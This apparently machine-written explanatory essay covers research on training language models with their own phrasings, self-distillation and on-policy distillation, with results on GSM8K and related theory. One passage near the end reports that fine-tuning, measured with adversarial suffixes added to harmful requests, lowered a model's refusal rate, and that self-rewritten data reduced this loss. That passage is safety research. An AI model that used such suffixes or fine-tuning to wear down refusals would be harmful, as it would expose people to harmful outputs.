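# Why a model's own phrasings can outperform expert demonstrations as supervision

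## Demonstrations, self-generated text and how the question arose

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on a fixed set of example answers, called demonstrations, which the model learns to predict token by token. People wrote the demonstrations for the first chat assistants. Experiments since then have found that a model often learns a task better, and loses less of what it could already do, from answers in its own phrasing than from correct answers that people wrote. The effect concerns ordinary skills such as arithmetic, as well as attempts to teach a model values or character through human-written examples.

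One problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, illustrates the puzzle. James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. The human solution takes three short lines: six pages a week to each friend, twelve pages a week in all, 624 pages a year. Another solution opens with a cheerful offer to help, counts four letters a week, multiplies by three pages and then by 52 weeks, and also reaches 624. This second solution began as an attempt by the small model that was to be trained on it. The attempt gave 312, and GPT-4, a stronger model, corrected it with as few changes as it could, so most of the wording is still the small model's.

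In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on solutions to a thousand GSM8K problems. Before this training, the model solved 41.3% of the test problems. Training on human solutions raised its score to 43.4%, while training on its own solutions, lightly corrected by GPT-4, raised it to 56.2%. GPT-4's corrections may have added some outside skill to the data, but Mistral also reached 51.0% after training on human solutions that it had restated without GPT-4's help.

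### How fine-tuning works, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. During SFT the training program feeds the model the prompt *x* and the opening of the demonstration, looks up the probability that the model gives to the demonstration's next token, and adjusts the model's weights to raise it. The quantity to minimise, summed over the *T* tokens of the answer *y*, is

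$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The prompt's own tokens usually do not count towards this loss.

The lower the probability the model gives a demonstrated token, the stronger the push. If the probability is 0.9, the push on that token's score is proportional to 0.1; if it is 0.01, the push is proportional to 0.99. In an answer with unfamiliar phrasing, much of the push therefore falls on tokens where the writer chose different words than the model would have, whether or not the arithmetic depends on that choice.

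During SFT, the model also predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, whereas in use it must continue from its own. A mistake early in an answer can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

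Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short answer the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with a rare synonym that has a probability of 1/64 lowers the product to 1/1024 and doubles the perplexity to about 5.7, even though the meaning stays the same.

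For Mistral, the human GSM8K solutions had a perplexity of about 4.5 and the lightly corrected ones about 1.7. Some of that gap may come from formatting, because the human solutions printed by Ren and colleagues repeat each calculation between double angle brackets. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a solution is correct. A model wrote the first attempt at the letter problem in its own wording and still got the wrong answer, 312.

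### Where the training text comes from

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions, and a language model is a policy that selects tokens. On-policy data is text sampled from the model in its current state during training. Off-policy data is text from any other source, whether a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Answers that a model wrote last week were on-policy then, but they become off-policy after thousands of updates change what the model would write.

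Distillation means training one model, the student, on a signal from another, the teacher. Lambert distinguishes two senses in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. In everyday use, "distilling" means fine-tuning a weaker model on text that a stronger one has written, which is SFT with a machine as the demonstrator.

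In both uses, the teacher can write the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Imitating a teacher's texts is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning from a final grade is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves.

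The teacher can be the same model as the student, an arrangement called self-distillation. It usually has privileged context, meaning text that the student doesn't see. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher sees an expert's demonstration along with the question. The student sees only the question, writes an answer, and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns at each step of that answer. *iSDFT* (2026), a later variant of the method, points out that the student generates the text while the demonstration shapes the target probabilities. A human expert can therefore strongly influence training that is wholly on-policy.

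The experiments in this field draw their training text from four sources.

| Source | In the case of the letter problem | Relation to the model in training | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | An annotator's three-line solution | Off-policy | They write the answer |
| Written by another model | GPT-4's own solution | Off-policy, though the wording is often familiar | They choose the problems and may check the answers |
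| Self-generated or self-rewritten, then fixed | The model's own restatement of the annotator's solution, saved before training | Close to on-policy at first, less so after each update | They write the original, or the answer key that filters the model's attempts |
| Sampled on-policy during training | A fresh solution from the current model, which a teacher or grader scores | On-policy | They supply the grades, the answer key or the privileged context |

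A real data set can fit more than one row. Mistral's solutions with GPT-4's corrections, for example, are mostly self-generated but partly written by another model. Rows also tend to differ in several ways at once. Replacing an annotator's solutions with GPT-4's changes the wording, the amount of detail and perhaps the number of errors. Four things need separate treatment: how familiar the wording is, whether the content is correct, whether the text comes from the model's current state, and what human input steered the sampling.

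### History: from paid writers to model-written text

The projects in this short history set out to build better models. None of them was a test of whose wording teaches best.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for chat assistants. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 13,000 prompts turned GPT-3 into a first assistant. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model outputs, a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in its prompt, then the SFT model, and rated the models trained with reinforcement learning highest.

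The last stage was what is now called on-policy training. The model learned from its own answers, and people judged those answers instead of writing their own, as they had earlier. The ranking doesn't show that the model's phrasing caused the gain, though, because this stage also added new prompts and many new human judgments. Scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so on-policy training did not by itself prevent forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

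In the same month, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own correct solutions in *STaR*. They showed the six-billion-parameter GPT-J a few worked examples and asked it to reason through each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the improved model to produce the next batch. In an early use of privileged context, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint in the prompt when it failed, collected the reasoning that led up to that answer, and deleted the hint before training.

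STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, against 60.0% for GPT-J trained on final answers alone. On GSM8K the figures were 10.7% and 5.8%. Because the comparison model was trained without any reasoning, these results don't show that self-written reasoning is better than human-written reasoning, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. The closest to a direct comparison was a small survey in which crowdworkers preferred STaR's explanations to human ones from an earlier data set. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this preference to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people. They also note that filtering by final answer lets some bad reasoning through, since a guess among five options is right about a fifth of the time.

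Meta's report on its *Llama 2* (2023) models came closer to the question. Meta's developers replaced millions of third-party examples with a smaller, cleaner collection, and stopped after 27,540 annotations. They then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the model trained on such data, and found the samples "often competitive with SFT data handwritten by human annotators". They moved their annotation budget from writing answers to comparing them.

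*Llama 2* bases its explanation on quality. Even proficient annotators vary a good deal, so a model that imitates them learns from their worst work as well as their best, and its performance is limited by the skill of the best writers among them. People can still tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either. This argument does not depend on whether the wording is familiar to the model, and the check on 180 examples compared the quality of the texts, not how much a model would learn from each. The project also encountered forgetting when one version, trained only on the best samples from its immediate predecessor, became worse at rhyming poems. Adding top samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

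Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, has since moved largely to synthetic data, meaning text written at least partly by AI models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which had a model critique and revise its own answers, was an early large-scale example. Lambert attributes the wider shift to cost, speed and the arrival of GPT-4-class models. He estimates that a human preference judgment costs from one to more than ten dollars, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Synthetic data sets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). Lambert thinks synthetic text has largely displaced human writing as the source of SFT answers, but that human preference data remains valuable to the leading companies.

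He also thinks that Llama 2 was not yet reliable enough to produce training data, which is in tension with Meta's own finding. Ren and colleagues' experience partly supports him, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model often failed when they asked it to restate human solutions. Most of the synthetic text in this period came from stronger models and was used to train weaker ones. Its success shows that model-written answers can replace human ones at scale, but not whether a model gains anything from its *own* phrasing. That question became pressing for frontier developers, who have no stronger model to copy. One response is self-distillation with a hint as privileged context, which the coding-tool company Cursor used to train its Composer 2.5 model.

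### What "outperform" can mean

One kind of training text can outperform another in accuracy on the new task, generalisation beyond the training questions, or retention of older abilities, and the sizes of these effects can differ widely within a single experiment. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each human answer as a reference, asked it to write its own response, and fine-tuned it on the result. If the model's final answer to a mathematics problem didn't match the reference, they kept the human version.

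On GSM8K, the model scored 29.4% before any training, 31.9% after training on the human solutions and 34.4% after training on its rewrites. General helpfulness was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. That rate was 66.0% before training, 23.4% after training on the human solutions and 66.7% after training on the rewrites. The rewrites therefore had an advantage over the human solutions of 2.5 points on the new task and about 43 points on retention of general helpfulness.

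To test generalisation, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters of 2025 and then asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The model answered 80% of these correctly after ordinary SFT and 98% after self-distillation, a wider gap than on direct questions.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis of self-distillation and SFT, finds little difference between them when a model learns a single task. It looks for self-distillation's advantage in what happens to earlier knowledge when the model learns several tasks in sequence.

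## What theory says about learning from one's own text

Much of the relevant theory predates chat assistants and comes from imitation learning, the study of how a robot or program can learn to act by copying an expert. SFT is a special case in which every action is a token.

### Compounding errors

A small error rate can do great damage in a long answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the length. Suppose a model has learned from an expert's texts and, at the points those texts pass through, picks a wrong token with average probability ε. Over an answer of *T* tokens, the chance that it has made at least one mistake by any given position is at most *T*ε. In the worst case it never recovers from that mistake, and every later token is wrong too. Each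 position therefore adds at most *T*ε expected mistakes, and *T* positions add at most *T*²ε:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here π is the learner, π* is the expert, and *J* is the expected total cost, with a cost of at most 1 per token.

For a 1,000-token answer with an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, so it doesn't rule out an answer that is wrong throughout. The bound overstates the number of mistakes because the model usually gets some way before its first one. If the model had a 0.001 chance of error at each token until its first mistake, and every token after that were wrong, the expected number of wrong tokens would be about 368. For a 100-token answer it would be about 5, so an answer ten times as long would have about 75 times as many wrong tokens.

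Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

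The improved bound comes from handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At each stage, the learner takes the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes the outcome only if it disagrees with the expert there. The average probability of disagreement is ε, and *u* is the most mistakes that one wrong step can add when the expert takes over afterwards. After *T* handovers the learner is in full control, and it makes at most *uT*ε more mistakes than the expert on average. With the same numbers as before, that is one mistake if *u* is 1 and 20 if *u* is 20. If a single wrong step ruins the whole answer, *u* is 1,000 and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also differ in meaning, because DAgger's ε is measured in the learner's own situations, where a low rate may be harder to reach.

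On-policy distillation has the same structure as DAgger, with a teacher model in the expert's place. DAgger's theorem supports training a model at the points its own text reaches, with the expert supplying the right action at each one. It gives no reason to prefer the model's own words as the training target. Demonstrations that the model has rewritten in its own words provide part of the benefit, because their openings resemble those the model will produce, but no expert corrects the model's new mistakes.

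DAgger also assumes an expert who can give good advice anywhere, which teacher models often can't do. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) found that the usual training signal becomes fragile on long student answers that drift from text the teacher would normally produce.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) raised a more basic objection. They showed that imitation of fixed demonstrations can avoid any dependence on length if it uses the log loss, which is the loss that SFT already uses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a finite class Π of possible models. If the class contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ, training on *n* complete demonstrations gives

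$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The Hellinger distance *D_H* measures how far apart the model's and the expert's distributions over whole answers are. If a grader scores answers from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most *D_H* below the expert's. With 100,000 demonstrations and a class for which log(|Π|/δ) is 500, the squared distance is at most 0.01, so this gap is at most 0.1, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000.

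This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who fix the error rate per token and ask how much harm it can do, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of complete demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, and the log loss summed over an answer depends on the probability the model gives the whole answer.

The assumption that the model class contains the expert fails when a small model imitates a much stronger one, or when the expert uses information that the model never receives. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some model in the class is close to the expert, but next-token training produces another whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to sequence length. They also prove that any method that sums token-by-token losses, including on-policy methods for online imitation, has an error factor that grows at least linearly with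 length in the worst case. An estimator without this growth exists, but it is impractical to compute.

Errors in the demonstrations can restore the advantage of on-policy learning. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Sriraman and colleagues on experts whose actions contain noise. Matching the clean expert from fixed data can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with sequence length, whereas for an on-policy algorithm given a description of how the noise arises, the number grows only polynomially. Human annotators also make mistakes, but the training algorithm has no exact description of them.

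Compounding errors matter most for long reasoning and multi-step tasks. Solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K are short, so compounding errors probably do not fully explain the gains that Ren and colleagues found there.

### How much of the signal goes to wording

SFT pushes hardest on improbable tokens, so unfamiliar wording can take up most of the training signal. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. One carries the content, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The other nine are matters of style, and the model gives each a probability of 0.05 in the expert's wording and 0.8 in its own.

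| | Expert's wording | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the content token | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Loss on the nine style tokens | 26.96 | 2.01 |
| Content's share of the loss | 8% | 53% |
| Content's share of the push on token scores | 10% | 33% |
| Perplexity of the answer | 18.7 | 1.5 |

The push in the fourth row is one minus the token's probability. By this measure, the model's own wording still has an advantage, but a smaller one than it has by loss.

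The content token receives the same push in both columns, so style can harm learning only indirectly. The style tokens' updates may change weights that the content also uses, or they may take up most of the total update size that the training program allows. The harm should fade when all the demonstrations share one style, since the model soon learns it and the style tokens become probable. It would last longer with a varied group of annotators. Low perplexity can't be the only aim, because a model learns almost nothing from an answer in which every token already has a probability near 1.

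Consistent with this account, the blog essay *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* cites a finding by Diao and colleagues that SFT data contains many tokens where the model confidently predicts a different one. Training on those tokens could disturb what the model already represents.

Sampling from the model doesn't guarantee a training signal that favours correct answers, however. In on-policy self-distillation where the teacher sees a worked solution and the student doesn't, the two can disagree more about words such as "wait" than about mathematical terms. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews work by Armandpour and colleagues, who compared the teacher's push at each token with an ideal push towards a correct answer and found that only about half pointed in the right direction. Training on those tokens alone would, they estimate, improve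 the signal ten to fifteen times, but identifying them requires knowing how the answer turns out, and no training method has yet achieved the gain. Supervising more tokens doesn't make up for this. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each increase in the number of supervised tokens brought a smaller improvement, possibly because different positions in an answer produce overlapping updates.

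### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Write *p* for the teacher's distribution and *q* for the student's. The forward and reverse divergences are

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL averages over texts the teacher would write. It equals the expected SFT loss on those texts plus a constant that the student can't change. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives SFT this way, as distillation in which one sampled token replaces the teacher's full set of probabilities. Reverse KL averages over texts the student would write, so it is a natural objective for on-policy training.

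Suppose a teacher solves a problem with algebra 49.5% of the time, with a table 49.5% of the time, and mixes the two incoherently the remaining 1%. The student is too limited to copy this pattern. It can either give all three outcomes equal probability or give algebra 98% and the other two 1% each.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated on algebra | 1.59 | 0.63 |

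Forward KL heavily penalises a student that almost never uses a method the teacher uses half the time, so it favours the student that spreads its probability across methods, even though a third of that student's answers are muddled. Reverse KL heavily penalises text that the teacher would almost never write, so it favours the student that almost always uses algebra.

Di and colleagues extend the comparison to several teachers, counting the model's starting state as one of them. Forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL leads to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. If there are two possible answers, and an expert gives the right one 99% while a second teacher gives each 50%, the ordinary average puts 74.5% on the right answer and the geometric mean about 91%. Reverse KL therefore preserves more of the expert's confidence when the other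 teacher is uncertain. If the second teacher instead gives the right answer only 0.01%, the ordinary average still puts 49.5% on it, but the geometric mean puts only about 9%, so reverse KL does worse when the other teacher is confidently wrong.

The contrast between forward and reverse KL depends on the student being unable to match the teacher exactly. If it could, both divergences would reach zero at the same point, and direction would affect only how training got there. Experiments that separate direction from sampling also challenge this account. The study that introduced on-policy self-distillation with worked solutions used forward KL on the student's own text, and models trained by that method still lose variety, as Robert and Qader point out. The *Distributional Lens* essay calls the KL account of forgetting "useful but incomplete", because reinforcement learning often preserves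 old abilities even without an explicit KL penalty. Where the text comes from and which divergence the training minimises are separate choices, and an experiment that changes both can't show which one mattered.

### When the expert knows something the learner does not

An annotator who has just looked up a date states it confidently. The training text includes the statement but not the lookup, so a model that hasn't already learned the date can learn from it to state dates confidently.

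Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record sees box 1 opened half the time and box 2 the other half, always with a prize inside. When the model acts for itself, it reasonably picks at random, but then it treats its pick as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. To predict correctly, the model must treat its own choice as an intervention that reveals nothing about the boxes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the argument to language models: people wrote the training text using facts that the model can't see, and the model may take a claim it has just generated as evidence that the claim is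 true.

On-policy training can help when the expert knows something the learner doesn't, if the learner can infer it from feedback. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this in a game with five levers, one of them correct in each round. The expert knew the correct lever, while the learner saw only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings the off-policy learner chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The paper's proof applies only if the learner can recover from early mistakes and the history eventually reveals the hidden fact. A language model answering from memory gets no such feedback, and an expert's answer restated in the model's own words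 still contains the fact the model didn't know.

Self-distillation can bring the problem back through the teacher's privileged context. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove that training cannot remove part of the student's loss. That part equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution hidden from the student, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If two hidden solutions are equally likely and lead to different next tokens, the student's best prediction gives each token 50%, which leaves a loss of log 2, about 0.69. In their experiments, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell, and the trained models increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. The irremovable part has no effect on the weights when averaged over possible solutions, so their explanation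 depends on noise in individual updates, which they argue accumulates as the useful part of the signal shrinks.

How well the student learns depends heavily on the kind of privileged context the teacher sees. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra context, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps without the worked calculation. Robotics research suggests a rule consistent with these results, that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student could infer it from what it will have when deployed.

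### The information limit

A sample from a model depends on the world only through the model's weights and the prompt. It can't contain a fact about the world that is missing from both, except by a lucky guess, with nothing to show that the guess is correct. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

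For on-policy samples there is an even stronger result. If a model trains on its own unfiltered text at its ordinary sampling settings, the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Any systematic gain must come from something that makes the training text or the target differ from what the model would produce anyway. An answer key can do this by selecting the good attempts, as in STaR. If a quarter of the attempts pass, learning that a particular attempt passed provides two bits of information. A reward provides similar information, and privileged context can provide much more. The other possible source of gain is a change that helps the model make better use of what it already knows.

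According to the *Distributional Lens* essay, Zhang and colleagues improved a model's coding by training it on one of its own completions per prompt, with no check for correctness. Even samples drawn at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities and here produced gibberish, led to some improvement. These results need not violate the limit, because neither requires a new fact. Changing the temperature makes the training text differ from the model's ordinary output, and a fixed set of samples becomes off-policy as soon as training begins. The model may have just learned to choose better among continuations it could already write.

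He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, found a clearer case of a model learning to make better use of what it already knew. They trained three Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. Training the smallest to match a teacher that could see the solution shortened its reasoning and lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 14.8% to about 9.4%. Reversing the training, so that it pushed the models away from the teacher, made their reasoning much longer and raised their scores steeply. Scores still rose when the teacher saw the solution to a different, randomly chosen problem, going from about 14%, 23% and 27% to 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% after 30 steps. An unrelated solution can't have taught the models how to solve the problem they were given. With further training, the answers ran into the length limit and scores collapsed.

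The title of He and colleagues' paper goes further than their evidence. They tested models on mathematics problems that the models could often solve by reasoning for longer. Robert and Qader also warn that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models. By contrast, when Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about disasters that happened in 2025, the teacher's context contained facts that longer reasoning could not have produced.

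### Hints on a reasoning graph

*Learning without Overwriting* combines these ideas in a single theoretical model of self-distillation, which treats reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are states of an argument, such as equations or claims. States that are easy reformulations of one another form a cluster. A few hard steps lead from one cluster to another, and a task is complete when the walk ends in the right cluster. Before fine-tuning, the model moves easily within clusters and usually reaches a state from which a correct hard step is possible, but it seldom takes it.

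SFT and self-distillation start from the same set of correct paths. SFT imitates every step of a path. In self-distillation, the student generates its own path, while the teacher receives a hint that lists only the hard steps. The teacher and student agree on the easy steps, so training leaves those unchanged.

The difference appears when two tasks use the same easy region in conflicting ways. SFT on the new task gradually drives the probability of the conflicting old paths towards zero, and only old paths without a conflict are sure to survive. Under self-distillation, later tasks never lower the probability of a correct hard step that the model has already learned. But self-distillation also preserves the wrong turns that the model took within clusters before fine-tuning, which SFT can correct.

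The theory is consistent with the information limit because the hints come from correct paths supplied from outside. The model's own path determines where those hints can take effect. If the model almost never reaches the start of a hard step, it can fail to learn that step even while overall success looks high, and the failure shows only when the model has to resume from a later point.

Its guarantee against forgetting makes the strong assumption that tasks never conflict over the hard steps themselves. The comparison also changes both where the walk comes from and how many steps the training corrects. The proof of retention depends mainly on the small number of corrected steps, so SFT with a loss computed only on the hard steps might keep some of the same advantage. A test on Qwen3-1.7B, which learned algebra and then probability, does not settle this. Self-distillation preserved the model's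 algebra and SFT did not, but each hint changed the teacher at only one faulty branching point, and a cap kept that change small.

In practice, privileged context is often less selective than the theory's hints. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a teacher given a full reference solution changed its probabilities at every token, including those that were already right. When the teacher was instead given a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps, in the student's own style, its probabilities changed only where the reasoning had failed, and accuracy rose by 5.27 points more than with the reference solution.

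## Experiments that keep the content and change the wording

If unfamiliar phrasing draws training signal away from the content, as in the ten-token example, a model should learn more from the same solution when it is reworded in familiar phrasing. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning the same model on different wordings of the same problems and solutions, keeping the solutions as close as possible, and comparing the results. All the text is written before training begins, so these experiments can show whether wording matters, but not whether sampling from the model as it trains provides a further benefit.

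### One solution in several wordings

Ren and colleagues provided an early result of this kind, using up to 1,000 training examples per task. Their first comparison changed the content along with the wording. Mistral-7B scored 59.7% on GSM8K after training on solutions that GPT-4 wrote from the questions alone, compared with 43.4% after training on human solutions. Training on GPT-4's answers also gave higher scores on competition algebra problems from MATH, commonsense questions and two programming tests.

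An appendix to the paper describes a more controlled test, in which GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 each restated the human solutions in their own words, under instructions not to change the logic. In another version, GPT-4 added detail to the human solutions while keeping as much of the original wording as possible.

| Training text for Mistral-7B | Tokens per GSM8K solution | GSM8K perplexity | GSM8K score | MATH algebra score |
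|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 129 | 4.54 | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4's restatement of them | 157 | 4.77 | 47.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude's restatement of them | 160 | 2.90 | 61.4% | 24.2% |
| Human solutions plus GPT-4's added detail | 315 | 2.59 | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4's own solutions | 180 | 2.35 | 59.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4's own solutions, step by step | 283 | 2.27 | 57.4% | 23.9% |

Claude's restatements raised Mistral's GSM8K score by 18 points while making the solutions only about a quarter longer. GPT-4's restatements were almost the same length and added less than four points. Perplexity is consistent with this difference, since GPT-4's versions had slightly higher perplexity under Mistral than the human originals. On MATH algebra, however, GPT-4's restatements did better than Claude's despite their higher perplexity (3.5 against 2.8). Llama-2-13B, the other student, gained at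 most three points in mathematics from either restatement. The wording of a solution can make a large difference, but perplexity is an unreliable guide to which wording will work best for training.

The table is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that model-written solutions teach better because they are longer and more detailed. The longest solutions were the human ones with added detail, and they led to much lower scores than GPT-4's shorter ones. Asking GPT-4 to spell out every step lengthened its solutions and lowered the scores, by six points on MATH algebra. Length and detail may still explain part of the difference, because the untouched human solutions are the shortest and have the lowest scores on both tests. Some of them may skip steps that a small model needs.

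To vary familiarity more directly, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, measured how surprising each version was to the student, and sorted the versions into a lower-perplexity set and a higher-perplexity set. On MATH algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the lower-perplexity set and 23.1% after training on the other. Across two teachers (GPT-4 and Claude), two students and three tasks, the lower-perplexity set led to higher scores in all twelve comparisons, though in one the difference was only a tenth of a point.

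This result is weaker than it looks. The paraphrasing step didn't check whether the paraphrases preserved the solution. Claude's lower-perplexity set also has the same scores and nearly the same perplexities as its original answers, so it probably contains few paraphrases. The test therefore comes close to comparing originals with paraphrases, and a paraphrase can be worse for reasons other than unfamiliar wording.

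### Self-rewritten demonstrations

If the student model rewrites the human solutions itself, any improvement can't come from a more capable model's help. Ren and colleagues showed Mistral two of its own correct answers as examples of style and asked it to restate the human solutions. It often made mathematical errors. About 74% of its GSM8K restatements but only 24% of its MATH algebra restatements still ended in the right answer, and the researchers trained only on these.

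Mistral therefore scored higher on GSM8K with its own restatements (51.0%) than with human solutions (43.4%), despite training on fewer examples. The gains on the other two datasets were only one or two points. On MATH algebra, its 240 usable restatements gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human explanations, the restatements gave 69.0% and the originals 68.0%.

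Ren and colleagues also had Mistral answer the ECQA questions from scratch, up to five times each, and kept an attempt that chose the right option. Training on these answers gave 58.6%, more than nine points below training on the human explanations. When they read the answers, they found that many had reached the right option without sound reasoning. The wording was all Mistral's own, but filtering by final answer had let unsound reasoning through, as it did in STaR.

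In the "minimal change" method, GPT-4 lightly corrects the student's own attempts. Training on these corrected attempts gave Mistral 31.4% on MATH algebra and 69.9% on ECQA, close to the 30.2% and 72.2% it reached with GPT-4's own answers, which were longer on average. But Mistral learned almost as well from corrected attempts by Llama 2. It scored 54.7% on GSM8K with Llama 2's corrected attempts and 56.2% with its own, and on HumanEval, a small programming test, it did slightly better with Llama 2's. For Mistral, much of the benefit seems to come from wording that language models share.

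Yang and colleagues, whose self-rewritten demonstrations preserved general helpfulness so well, also found that rewriting reduced the damage fine-tuning did to safety but didn't prevent it. They gave Llama-2-7B chat harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase. When the requests carried an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes refusal less likely, the model answered safely 88.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 54.8% after training on human GSM8K solutions, and 65.6% after training on the rewrites. With Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, the rate was 26.5% after training on the originals and 72.7% after training on the rewrites.

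The more original answers they replaced with rewrites, the less the model's weights moved and the less it forgot. This supports their view that a mismatch between the training text and the model's usual output causes forgetting. Rewriting also helped when the original answers came from a model. Training on Alpaca, another instruction set, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, cut the helpfulness measure from 66.0% to 27.6%, while training on Llama's rewrites of those answers left it at 65.1%. In this case another model's wording was not familiar enough, which is at odds with Mistral's success with Llama's attempts.

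Most of these runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. When Yang and colleagues updated all the weights, the advantage on GSM8K shrank to 0.1 percentage points (35.0% against 34.9%), but the gap in helpfulness remained large (61.2% against 23.0%). Answer length may explain part of the helpfulness gap, because a model trained on three-line solutions may answer other questions just as briefly, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers.

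Later methods try to limit or improve the rewriting. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep the student's correct solutions, have it retry the other problems with guidance, and use the expert's text only when the retry fails. They also reweight the examples during training, and report better results than plain SFT on five mathematics benchmarks.

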